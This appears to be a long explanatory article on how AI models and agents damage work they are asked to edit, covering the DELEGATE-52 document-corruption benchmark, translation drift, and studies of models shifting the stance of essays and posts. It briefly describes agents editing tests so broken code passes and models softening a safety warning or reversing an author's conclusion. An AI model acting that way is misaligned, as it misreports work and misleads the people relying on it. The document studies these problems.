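Held-out tests can expose a program that works only in the cases the agent could see. They lose this advantage if the agent learns the results and keeps revising until the tests pass. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) measured the benefit of extra tests on 484 wrong patches that had passed the existing ones. The researchers added 493 tests, based on inputs where a wrong patch was shown to fail, and these rejected 264 of the patches. Most of the tasks without new tests lacked a second correct solution to confirm that a new test was fair.

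Stricter tests sometimes reject good work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) re-examined 60 patches that had passed a benchmark's tests but failed stronger ones. Eight were correct, and most of these had failed because a test required a detail of the official fix, such as the wording of a message, that the fault report didn't specify. Of 30 patches that had passed both sets of tests, three were wrong.

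An independent author can write tests without being influenced by the faulty code. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, this raised the share of faults caught from 14% to only 25%, and a second model that reads the same incomplete request may fill the gap with the same guess. For the bank, the author's knowledge of the approval rule matters more than independence. A supervisor could state the rule and have a model write the test code, though agents in *SpecGuardBench* (2026) built faithful checks from a specification in only 45 to 63% of tasks.

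Protecting the test files prevents an agent from making a test agree with broken code. It doesn't help with the bulk-reversal page, which no test covers, or with a test that had the wrong limit from the start. It can also preserve mistakes. The shop has a test for its pointless retries after a declined card, so an agent that can't edit that test can't remove the retries without failing it. An agent should be able to propose a change to a test, but someone who knows the purpose should approve it separately from the code.

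## Documents damaged by repeated delegated edits

Code usually has at least some tests, but a budget, contract or family tree usually has none. If a model damages a part it wasn't asked to edit, the error may therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

The risk depends on how the model makes the edit. In *regeneration*, the model receives the whole document and writes it all out again with the change included. To correct one date in a 4,000-token document, it has to reproduce all the other tokens, and it predicts each one the same way it generates new text, so an exact copy isn't guaranteed. Even if the model gets only one token in 100,000 wrong, each pass has a 4% chance of introducing an error, and twenty passes have a 55% chance of introducing at least one. As with repeated summaries, a later pass can't restore what an earlier one lost if the model receives only the latest version.

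In a *targeted edit*, the model writes only the old passage and the new one. An ordinary program then replaces the old passage with the new one and leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

### Edits that should cancel out

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives a long series of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, appeared in April 2026 and covers 52 professional domains whose documents are plain text, including accounting, recipes, subtitles, crystallography and Python code. The benchmark has 310 *work environments*, about six per domain. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually five to ten possible edits, and some related documents that the edits don't involve.

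Grading an edit normally requires a correct version for comparison. The researchers avoided writing correct versions for the benchmark's 2,125 editing tasks by pairing each edit with another that reverses it. A model that carries out both perfectly reproduces the original document, so the original serves as the answer.

One environment contains an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit. The model first has to split the ledger into separate files, one for each category of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it has to merge those files into one ledger in chronological order. The merged ledger should contain the same transactions as the original, with the same dates and amounts. If the model skips a payment during the split or mistypes an amount during the merge, the two ledgers will differ. The environment also includes Hack Club's chart of accounts, its reimbursement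 policy and three other documents as distractions. Other edits to this ledger include converting the amounts to euros and splitting the file by who received a reimbursement.

A split and a merge make up one *round trip*, which counts as two interactions. The main experiment chains ten round trips into a *relay*, each starting from the result of the last. The reconstruction score after *k* interactions is

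RS@*k* = sim(original document, document after *k*/2 round trips)

where sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1, written below as a percentage. RS@20 therefore compares the original with what is left after ten round trips.

The score can overstate how well a model did. If the model files a taxi fare under food but copies the entry correctly, the merge puts the entry back where it belongs and the mistake doesn't lower the score. The researchers also had GPT 5.4 classify about 12,400 editing steps. Models at least partly attempted the instruction in 94% of them, but in 17% they did only part of the job, which is probably easier to reverse than a full edit.

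### Scores after twenty interactions

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models, six of which are shown here with their April 2026 scores:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
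| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The top three models lost an average of 25 points of similarity, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. The loss varied enormously from one document to the next. The 25-point figure is not the share of edits that went wrong, though IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* could give that impression.

A short trial would not have predicted the final ranking. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly the same score after two interactions but were 16 points apart after twenty.

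Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98% at the end, the level at which Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally preserved repetitive and highly structured documents better than ordinary prose.

The Python result is encouraging, but DELEGATE-52 tests for a different problem from the one in the online shop, where the agents didn't know the reason for the retry limit. Its instructions are precise and the correct final result is always clear, so a model can do well by keeping code intact through many transformations, even if nothing in the code explains its purpose.

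The scores will also soon be out of date, because later models probably lose less. OpenAI's models went from 14.7% with the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5% with GPT 5.4, which is from March 2026.

### Sudden losses behind a smooth curve

GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip and 71.5% after ten. If every round trip had preserved 94.3% of the remaining score, the score after ten would have been about 56% (0.943¹⁰), so the later round trips reduced it by a smaller share, on average, than the first. By the tenth round trip, the model was losing less than 1% of the remaining score.

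Part of this slowdown comes from the experiment's design. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so later round trips repeated earlier ones, and repeated edits do less harm than new ones. In a separate test with one environment from each of 50 domains, GPT 5.4 finished at 87.1% when it repeated a single pair of edits ten times, but at 66.9% when it cycled through different ones. People who keep making new requests would probably see less of a slowdown.

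Averaging over unlike documents has a similar effect. Suppose half the documents never lose anything and the other half lose 11.4% of their remaining score in every round trip. The average loss in the first round trip is 5.7%, the same as GPT 5.4's. After ten round trips, the average score is 65%, rather than the 56% it would be if every document lost 5.7% each time, because the fragile documents lose fewer points in each trip as their scores fall.

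The paper's error analysis supports the idea that some documents fare much worse than others. It defines a *critical failure* as a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points. GPT 5.4 had at least one in 14% of relays after two interactions and in 55% after twenty. These failures accounted for 81% of its total score loss, and for an even larger share in nearly all the other models.

GPT 5.4 lost an average of 26.4 points per relay to critical failures, but that average includes the 45% of relays that had none. The relays with at least one critical failure therefore lost an average of about 48 points to them. Smaller drops added up to about 6 points per relay. The total is slightly more than the net loss of 28.5 points because scores sometimes recover. So a typical document either had fairly minor damage or lost roughly half its score, and few losses were close to the average.

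Independent errors in copying single tokens, as in the calculation at the start of this section, would mostly cause small losses. The large losses look more like a whole step failing, such as leaving out one category of expenses when merging the ledger. So an owner who carefully checks the first few edits and finds nothing wrong has learned little about the next edit.

Damage persists from one round to the next and keeps growing, which Laban and colleagues describe as compounding, but the losses don't accelerate. When they extended the relays to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7% with no sign of levelling off. They describe the effect of document length as a snowball, because every additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after twenty. The effect grew about fivefold over ten times as many interactions, which is slower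 than proportional growth. Length still made a large difference in this test of five domains, where documents of about 1,000 tokens finished at 91.4% and those of about 10,000 at 59.9%.

Better models also do a kind of damage that is harder to notice. For 38 domains, the researchers counted elements such as ledger entries before and after editing, and divided the loss into two parts:

deletion = 1 − coverage

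corruption = coverage − score

Coverage is the number of elements in the returned document divided by the number in the original, capped at 1. If a ledger of 200 entries comes back with 190 and a score of 0.80, deletion accounts for 0.05 of the lost 0.20 and corruption for 0.15. Deletion caused 70 to 73% of the loss in two of the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22 to 27% in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method somewhat understates deletion, because a ledger that loses ten entries and gains ten invented ones still has full coverage.

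Shanti Greene, a data scientist whom IT Brew interviewed, recommends checking word counts for documents that aren't supposed to change. A word count would catch a missing page, but it would do little to catch the altered entries that make up most of the loss with the stronger models, because a wrong amount in a ledger doesn't change the number of words. Greene also suggests having every agent save its output and instructions at each stage, which is more useful here because someone can then find the step where an amount changed.

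### Why a parser finds what a similarity score misses

A score that only counts matching characters can misjudge how much an edit damages a document. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g in a recipe ruins the dish but alters only one character, fewer than rewriting the amount as 0.2 kg, which makes no difference to the dish.

Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a *parser* for each domain, a program that turns the text into structured data. The recipe parser extracts the ingredients with quantities and units, the steps, and any tips. A second program compares the data from the two versions and computes a score, weighted 40% for ingredients, 40% for steps and 20% for tips. The order of the ingredient list does not affect the score. To test the scoring, the researchers removed parts of each document and required the score to fall at least in proportion to the amount removed.

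They then used the parsers' scores to assess several generic methods on 9,851 edited documents. Methods based on matching characters or words tended to score harmless rewording too low. Model judges erred in the other direction, as did *embeddings*, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. These methods often gave a high score to a damaged ledger, which still looks very much like the original.

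GPT 5.4 as a judge was the best of the generic methods. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the parsers' scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the documents in the same order. Among documents within 20% of their original length, where missing text no longer makes the damage obvious, the correlation was only 0.47, so the judge accounted for about 22% of the variation. Asking a second model whether a document's meaning has changed is therefore a weak check on the kind of damage that better models cause.

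This comparison treats the parsers as correct, but a parser can't detect damage to anything it doesn't extract, and somebody has to decide what to extract and how much each part counts. The benchmark is also a weak test of whether written reasons survive, because the researchers preferred documents in which comments made up no more than about 10% of the content. For somebody who wants to preserve intent, a lost comment explaining an odd payment may matter more than a misspelt payee. *WordEval* (2026) similarly reports editing failures in Word files that comparisons of the visible text or of screenshots don't detect.

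### Whether better editing tools would help

The models in the main experiment had no tools and regenerated every file. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with a simple *harness*, software through which a model could read, write and delete files and run Python programs. All four did worse with the harness, by six points on average. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

The programmer Simon Willison objected to this test in May 2026, in the Hacker News discussion of the paper, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, because the harness had no command for replacing or inserting a passage. A model that read a file and wrote it back was still regenerating it. The models could have written Python code to make targeted changes, but GPT 5.4 relied on code alone for only 45% of its edits and wrote the files out itself for 49%. The experiment therefore shows that access to files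 and Python isn't enough to prevent damage, but it doesn't test the editing tools in most coding agents.

Microsoft, the researchers' employer, published a clarification the same month. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, using a simplified harness that doesn't represent products built for a particular workflow. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19 to 34%, with less than 1% for Python. The scores don't measure whether users completed their tasks or were satisfied. Microsoft adds that verification and specialised tools can reduce the damage in real products.

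Both points are fair, and they limit what anyone can infer about a commercial product from these scores. But neither Willison's comment nor the clarification includes a measurement of how much the scores would improve with better tools. The size of the improvement isn't obvious, because many of the tasks reorganise a whole document. To split a ledger by category, an agent has to move every entry, and a command that replaces one passage is poorly suited to that. A command that moves text without retyping it would work better. Another participant in the Hacker News discussion asked for one after seeing comments disappear when Claude Code moved part of a function to another file. Others in the discussion pointed out that many people paste their documents into a chat window, where the model normally regenerates the text.

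Targeted edits can also change the wrong passage. According to Willison (July 2026), Claude's editing tool searches for a passage and replaces it, while OpenAI's Codex applies a patch, a list of changes much like a diff. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested the search-and-replace format with edits known to be correct, so that only the format could cause a failure. The format failed in 11 of 97 cases, always because the passage occurred more than once and the program changed the first occurrence. Willison also describes a stricter tool that rejects an edit unless the passage is unique, and returns a diff for checking.

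When models have to produce the edits themselves, regenerating the whole file can even be more accurate than making targeted edits. *AiXapply* (November 2026) compared three ways for DeepSeek-v3.2 to edit a code file. The model was right 92% of the time when it wrote out the full file, 75% with search and replace, and 56% with a diff. The main drawback the paper finds in full rewriting is that the model has to generate all the unchanged text. These figures are for single changes, however, and some failed targeted edits are easy to notice because the program can't find the passage and rejects the edit, whereas a wrong number in a regenerated file doesn't trigger an error like this.

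The result also depends heavily on the model. In *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026), a September study of configuration files, Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the whole file faithfully in 97.6% of cases. A "flash" model did so in only 2.4%, because it usually rearranged the entire file. Even at 97.6%, twenty edits in a row would all be faithful only about 62% of the time if failures were independent. Diffs also did poorly, because strict programs often rejected them and lenient ones could apply them wrongly without warning. The paper's remedy is to have the model propose only which field to change and its new value, and have an ordinary program write the file. That works well for settings, but an essay has no equivalent list of fields.

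Systems that write papers must also choose between regenerating text and editing it in place. *PatchWrite* (2026) edits particular lines in each round of revision, replacing a procedure that regenerated the entire section. If the model proposes an invalid or overlong edit, however, the system goes back to rewriting the section, which again risks unintended changes to the rest of the text.

Leaving the rest of a document untouched isn't always right either. If a researcher corrects the number of participants from 400 to 40, the abstract should probably stop calling the study large. *EditPropBench* (2026) tested whether models make such follow-on changes throughout a scientific manuscript after a change to one fact. In the hard cases, where the dependent sentence doesn't repeat the fact, the best system in May 2026 missed about 30% of the necessary changes. If the owner forbids all other edits,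 these outdated sentences remain. It seems safer to let the model look for them but show each additional change separately, so that the owner can accept or reject it.

### Chains of translation

Distortion also builds up when a model has to reword the whole text, as in translation. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small language models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. They used 150 texts from each of three collections: news, books and film scripts. To measure factual accuracy, another model broke each new version into single statements and checked them against the original.

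The model Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly translated a news item into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds, the load was a single slab and the car was damaged rather than written off. By the tenth round, a bus was fined in dollars. By the fiftieth, the fine had become compensation and the story included an explosion, and by the hundredth, the money went to a small car. Nearly every version reads like a possible news story, so a reader who sees only the last one has little reason to suspect how much the story has changed.

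Translation through French, German or Dutch preserved the facts much better than translation through Thai or Chinese. With Llama, accuracy on the news texts fell about four and a half times as fast through Thai as through French. With Mistral-7B, another small model, it fell more than five times as fast. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely a language resembles English and how common it was in the models' training data. Both explanations fit the results, and the experiment can't easily separate them.

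Mixing the two models at random had no consistent effect. With French, the mixture did slightly worse than either model alone, while with Thai it did better than Mistral but worse than Llama. So a second model is not a safeguard in itself, because it too receives only the latest version.

A lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, slowed the distortion. So did a more restrictive prompt that left the model less freedom to depart from the text. Neither prevented the distortion altogether. The models were small even by 2025 standards, and ordinary documents aren't translated a hundred times, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use today. The experiment is more useful as a warning against checking each version only against the previous one. Any two neighbouring versions of the lorry story may look close enough to approve, and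 the loss becomes obvious only when someone compares the latest version with the original.

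## Changes of meaning when a model revises prose

An engineer might write in a draft report, "I don't think the pump is safe above 60 degrees, because the seal failed in two of our five tests." If a colleague asks a model to polish the report, the sentence might come back as "While the pump performs well overall, further evaluation at higher temperatures may be beneficial." The new sentence sounds more professional, but it turns the warning into a suggestion and omits the seal failures.

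When a model revises prose, it tends to shift the meaning in one direction, as in this invented example, whereas the details in the translated lorry story could have changed in almost any direction. The new wording comes partly from the draft and partly from the kind of prose the model has learned to write. Developers also train models on people's ratings. Abdulhai, White and colleagues suggest in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) that this may favour text that convinces most people over text that says what one particular author meant. An author with an unusual opinion or way of putting things then gets back something more ordinary. Because these changes tend in the same direction, they don't cancel out over many documents as random errors partly do, and a second model with similar training is unlikely to reverse them.

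### Essays about money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini, which these participants could use however they liked. The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users because the model had written less than 40% of their text, including 12 who had refused to let it write any of their essay. They classed the other 27 as heavy users.

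GPT-4o then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people without a model. This is a relative increase, but the paper's introduction describes it as a 70% change from for or against to neutral, which could suggest that 70 out of 100 essays lost their position. The text doesn't state the two shares. If the significance test compared them directly, its result fits shares of about 42% among people without a model and about 71% among the heavy users.

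The comparison is also weaker than a fully randomized one. Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it, and people without a strong opinion about money may be more willing to let it write the essay. The questionnaire beforehand covered AI and writing habits, not money, so we can't tell whether a neutral essay misrepresents its author. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would remove the self-selection, but it would also dilute any effect.

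The paper reproduces two conversations from heavy users that show how neutral essays can come about. One participant asked for ideas, then for an introduction with the thesis that people need some money but that money alone can't make them happy. The balanced position was therefore at least partly the participant's own choice. The other participant asked for an objective opening, a subjective continuation and a conclusion, but never expressed an opinion. The model concluded that the relationship between money and happiness was "multifaceted". It filled a gap in the request with a default, much as models do when they write code.

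The light users' essays resembled those of people without a model, which suggests that using a model for information or advice needn't change an author's position. However, the light users also chose how to work, and they include the people who refused the model's text. Advice can also change the wording of a claim. One light user's draft said that money "is not needed for happiness", but after the model's suggestions the essay said that it "is not strictly necessary".

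Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied as the people who wrote alone. So an author's satisfaction is a poor test of whether a text still says what the author meant.

### Students and models revising the same drafts

The paper's second study avoids the problem of self-selected users because people and models revised the same drafts. In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote short essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the original drafts with five kinds of instruction: general revision, minimal edits, grammar only, completion and expansion. The models did this both with and without the expert's comments.

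One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to revise for grammar, changed the first part to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", even though the student's sentence had no grammatical mistakes. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The revision turns the student's objection into a question of timing, and the argument no longer makes sense because the reason now supports the cars while the conclusion still opposes them. Someone skimming the new version could easily miss the reversal, since it is fluent and uses nearly the same words.

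One example can't show whether the model made an isolated mistake or shifted the text towards a position it tends to favour. Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed the students' conclusions, even in grammar edits, and that the essays became more supportive of self-driving cars. They give examples but don't count how many conclusions changed.

Another student opened with a car accident that had injured some friends, discussed both sides, and ended wary of self-driving cars and unwilling to buy one. When revising the essay, the student took a firmer position, arguing that society should not popularise the cars because they encourage inattention, eliminate jobs and cope badly with the weather. GPT-5 mini's general revision kept the refusal to buy one, but only "at this time", and added support for "continued development and careful integration". It also changed the student's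 slippery road to an icy one and added impaired judgement as a partial cause of the accident.

The student arguably changed the essay's message more than the model did, but the student was entitled to change it, and a deliberate change of mind isn't drift. Measuring how much a revision differs from the draft can't distinguish deliberate changes from drift.

The results for "minimal edits" are less surprising than they sound, because the prompt told the models to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, not to make minimal edits. By one measure of distance, these revisions moved the essays by 0.23 to 0.31, which is within the range of 0.20 to 0.38 for revisions that expanded them.

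The grammar prompt was meant to limit the changes, but the expert's comments strongly affected its results. Without the comments, the three models moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 on another measure. With them, Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the essays by 0.033 and GPT-5 mini by 0.042. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so the models had conflicting instructions. The feedback was probably a large part of why the meaning changed, though the abstract presents it as striking that this happened even with expert feedback and a request for grammar edits alone. An author who wants only a grammar check is better off leaving a reviewer's other comments out of the prompt.

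### What an embedding can show about meaning

These distances are between the essays' embeddings, lists of numbers that should be close together when the content is similar. Abdulhai and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the essays differ most, to plot every essay as a point in two dimensions, with an arrow from each draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in different directions, while those for the models' revisions were longer, largely parallel and ended in an area with no human essays. The researchers found the same pattern with a second embedding model.

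This is good evidence that the models changed the essays systematically, but not that they changed what the essays claimed, because embeddings also respond to vocabulary and style. In general revisions, the models used 40 to 60% fewer pronouns and 57 to 90% more adjectives, which could change an essay's embedding a lot without changing its stance. Conversely, swapping the perks and the cons in the student's sentence reverses its meaning but leaves most of the words in place, so the embedding may hardly change. Embeddings also gave high scores to many damaged ledgers.

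A more direct test would be to have people read the draft and the revision, without knowing which was which, and say what the author believed. Nobody did this for the student essays. In the money study, the judge was another model, which may share some of the tendencies being studied.

The paper's third study compares pairs of reviews, one pair for each of about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In each pair, a detection program attributed one review to a person and the other to a model. About 17% of the human reviews listed clarity among a paper's main strengths, compared with 12% of the model-written ones. The model-written reviews also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13, a difference of 0.3 points, although the abstract reports a full point. Both reviews in a pair are about the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain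 these results. However, reviewers who have a model write their reviews may have different standards from those who don't, and the study can't show what they would have written themselves.

### More neutral or more extreme

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that included human readers. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. For each proposal, Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating of the proposal. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and usually very little. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it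 expressed their opinion better.

Other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing how they were written. Writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when they used AI. These figures exclude cases where the writer preferred the original. Most writers said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme, but they approved text that did.

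The models in the two studies had different information, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the neutral essays about money. In the British experiment, the model always received some information about the writer's opinion and could argue for it forcefully. Some of the heavy users in the money study never gave the model an opinion. A model may therefore tend to exaggerate a position it receives and supply a balanced one when it receives none. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies also used different models and measures.

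More input reduced the distortion. Across 20 of the rated qualities, the average difference was 10.5 points when the model had only a numerical rating, 6.0 when it had the full paragraph and was asked to improve it, and 4.8 when it was asked to rewrite the paragraph.

The direction can also depend on the topic. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to improve social media posts on contested subjects, with an explicit instruction to preserve the author's voice and meaning. They scored every post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and calculated

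shift = score of the revised post − score of the original

In that test, Google's Gemma 3 moved posts on feminism and every other topic except atheism towards the "in favour" side on average. It moved posts on atheism the other way. Most of the other models showed similar patterns. If the models had only made posts more emphatic, posts in favour would have moved up and posts against would have moved down, leaving an average shift close to zero. When a model shifts posts towards a position, it weakens the claims of authors who oppose that position and strengthens those of authors who support it.

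The scores again come from embeddings, so some of the shift may be a change of style. But they also reflect opinion, because the shifts changed in the expected direction when the researchers added an ideological viewpoint to the models' instructions. A model's stated opinion only roughly predicts how it will edit (a correlation of 0.41). For example, the models expressed a positive opinion of atheism but tended to move posts against it.

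### Reasons and qualifications that disappear

The engineer's sentence about the pump lost its "because" as well as its warning. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal stories rewritten by models, found a decline in causal connectives such as "because". The rewritten narrators looked back on their experience as if they already understood it, without working through the reasons. Instructions to preserve the author's voice reduced some of the changes, but causal connectives still declined. In a story this is mainly a loss of character, but in a report or a record of a decision, the causal link may be the only place where anyone wrote down the reason.

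Summaries can also remove the limits of a claim. A medical paper might report that a drug lowered blood pressure in 40 men over 60 during a twelve-week trial, and a summary might say that the drug lowers blood pressure. All the words in the summary come from the paper, but the claim now covers women, younger people and long-term use. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) calls this an overgeneralisation, meaning that the summary gives a general conclusion where the original has only a restricted one. General statements can make science easier to understand, as that paper accepts, but somebody who asks only for a summary hasn't asked for a broader claim and may not know that the original was narrower.

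A summary has to leave something out, and a qualification is easy to cut because the sentence still reads well without it. The original writer may consider that qualification the most important part. Checking that each statement in the summary matches a passage in the source will miss the omission unless the check also compares who and what each one covers.

### Instructions and interfaces that limit the changes

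There is only weak evidence that asking a model to preserve the meaning helps. The models in the social media study were always given this instruction and still shifted the meaning of the posts. The study didn't test them without it, so we can't tell how much it helped. Röttger and colleagues compared prompts with and without 113 words telling the model to preserve the writer's position. The added words did not significantly reduce how much more extreme the revisions made the writers seem.

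Warning the writers didn't help either. Some saw a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme and had to acknowledge it before editing and again before choosing a version. They edited no more often than writers who saw no warning and were just as likely to prefer the AI's text.

Selecting among several drafts worked better. Röttger and colleagues trained reward models, which score text, to predict how readers would perceive each draft, and used them to choose the drafts that distorted the writer's position least. This reduced the distortion, but writers accepted the selected drafts less often, so a company that judges its writing assistant by how often people accept its text would have a reason not to use this method.

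Changing the interface does not necessarily preserve authorship. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) tested ways to do this, including coaching instead of generic suggestions. Compared with writing alone, both kinds of help led people to include much more AI text and make fewer edits. Tailoring the help to the individual slightly increased the amount of AI text.

It is probably safest for the model to comment on a draft and the author to make the changes. The light users in the money study worked roughly like this, although they chose to rather than being assigned to. This takes more time than accepting a finished revision, and the author can still adopt a suggestion that softens a claim. An author could also lock the most important sentences so that the model can't edit them. That would preserve the engineer's warning about the pump word for word, but the model could still add reassuring sentences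 around it that make it seem unimportant.

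## Recording intent so that later changes can consult it

The payment provider blocked the online shop because none of the three agents that edited the retry code knew about the limit of 200 calls a minute. A short note could have prevented this, but a note helps only if someone writes it, the next agent reads it, and it still matches the code.

### What a useful record contains

An agent can read what the code does, so a record is most useful when it supplies what the code leaves out. For the retry limit, it could look like this:

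- Decision: try each card payment at most three times, 20 seconds apart. This applies to payments only, not to emails or stock updates.
- Goal: get payments through short outages at the provider.
- Constraint: the provider blocks any shop that makes more than 200 calls a minute.
- Reason: about 50 customers pay each minute, so three attempts each come to at most 150 calls.
- Rejected: ten attempts, which would reach 500 calls a minute in a long outage.
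- Owner: the head of payments.
- Reconsider if: the provider changes its limit, or more than 66 customers pay in a minute.

With this record, the first agent would have had grounds to keep payments out of the shared function. The second agent wanted ten attempts, which the record lists as rejected. The third agent could have shortened the wait safely, because three attempts per payment come to 150 calls a minute regardless of the wait. However, payments would no longer survive a 30-second outage. A comment reading "do not change" would have ruled out shortening the wait as well. From the recorded goal, a reader can also tell that retrying declined cards is accidental, since a retry helps in an outage but not after a bank has declined the card.

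A stated goal can help an agent notice requirements that nobody listed. Manning's *Introduction to Intent-Driven Development* describes a password reset that works as requested but leaves an intruder's sessions open. An agent that knows the purpose is to recover hijacked accounts has a reason to close those sessions.

An agent needs the owner's name to get approval for departing from the decision. The last line records when the decision stops applying, so that nobody has to obey a limit after the reason for it has gone.

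### Requirements files

In *specification-driven development*, someone writes a specification, and a coding agent then writes the code from it. The practice has spread faster than research on it. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public repositories and found no earlier broad study of the practice.

Two well-known tools are Spec Kit, from the code-hosting company GitHub, and Kiro, Amazon's coding environment. A team using Spec Kit first writes a "constitution", a list of principles for every change. GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* gives the example that every database migration needs a plan for undoing it. The user then describes one change, and the agent drafts a specification, asks about unclear points, and writes a technical plan and a task list before writing any code. A final command checks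 the result for gaps and adds tasks to close them. GitHub lists 30 integrations with coding agents. They all use the same sequence of text files, and each file is input to the next phase.

Kiro keeps a requirements file, a design file and a tasks file for each feature. The user normally reviews each file before Kiro generates the next, though a "Quick Spec" mode skips the reviews. The files can stay in the repository with the code, and a user can bring them into a later session by typing "#spec" and choosing the feature. Kiro's *Best practices* suggests using this to ask why the team chose one login method over another. That works only if somebody put the reason in the design file. An agent working on a different feature may never load that file.

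In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) describes trying Kiro and Spec Kit in September 2025. Kiro turned a small bug into four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria. With Spec Kit, the agent wrote notes about existing classes, then treated the notes as a new specification and created the classes again. Both tools have changed since. Kiro now has a separate format for bug fixes, and its documentation recommends an ordinary chat for simple fixes.

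A requirements file also records the owner's intent only as far as the owner contributed to it. In six of the student projects in *Is This Code Mine?*, agents committed every specification. Across all the projects, 14% of specifications arrived in the same commit as the code they describe, so the project history can't show which came first. If an agent fills a gap with a guess and the student doesn't notice, the guess becomes a written requirement, and later agents can't tell it from something the student wanted.

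### Fixed sentence patterns

Kiro writes requirements in a notation called EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. Garner (2026), in *Distilling Intent from Code*, lists its five patterns, which the bank could use like this:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| WHEN condition THE SYSTEM SHALL behaviour | WHEN a clerk tries to reverse a fee above $250 THE SYSTEM SHALL request a supervisor's approval |
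| IF condition THEN THE SYSTEM SHALL behaviour | IF the supervisor refuses THEN THE SYSTEM SHALL leave the fee in place |
| WHILE state THE SYSTEM SHALL behaviour | WHILE a request is open THE SYSTEM SHALL reject a second request for the same fee |
| WHERE feature included THE SYSTEM SHALL behaviour | WHERE the bank has bulk reversals THE SYSTEM SHALL apply the limit to each fee |
| THE SYSTEM SHALL behaviour | THE SYSTEM SHALL record who approved each reversal |

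The patterns make some omissions easier to notice. For example, someone who writes the first line may well ask what happens if the supervisor refuses. For bug fixes, Kiro adds the phrase "SHALL CONTINUE TO" to mark behaviour that the fix must not change. This addresses the common problem of new code breaking old requirements.

Requirements in this form can still be ambiguous, although Kiro's *Feature Specs* describes them as unambiguous. "WHEN a user submits a list THE SYSTEM SHALL remove duplicates" fits the pattern but has both meanings that Lahiri pointed out. The patterns also have no place for a reason. The first line of the table doesn't explain why the bank wants a supervisor, so an agent couldn't use it to decide whether an automated fraud check would do instead.

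### Decision records, links and stored conversations

An *architecture decision record* is a short file about a single decision. In the format the programmer Michael Nygard proposed in 2011, it has a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. The status shows whether a later decision has replaced this one. The format has no separate field for an owner or for the circumstances that would make the decision obsolete, but a team can add both.

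Eisele, in *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy*, recommends keeping few such records. A record is worth having if a future team might otherwise repeat an expensive investigation and a comment in the code can't justify what the code does. If every local choice has a record, the few that matter are hard to find. By this test, the retry limit needs only a comment beside the number three, where any agent that edits the line will find it. But comments can disappear when an agent reorganises the code, as the shop's first agent did. The reason is more likely to survive if it is in both a short comment and a separate record that the comment names.

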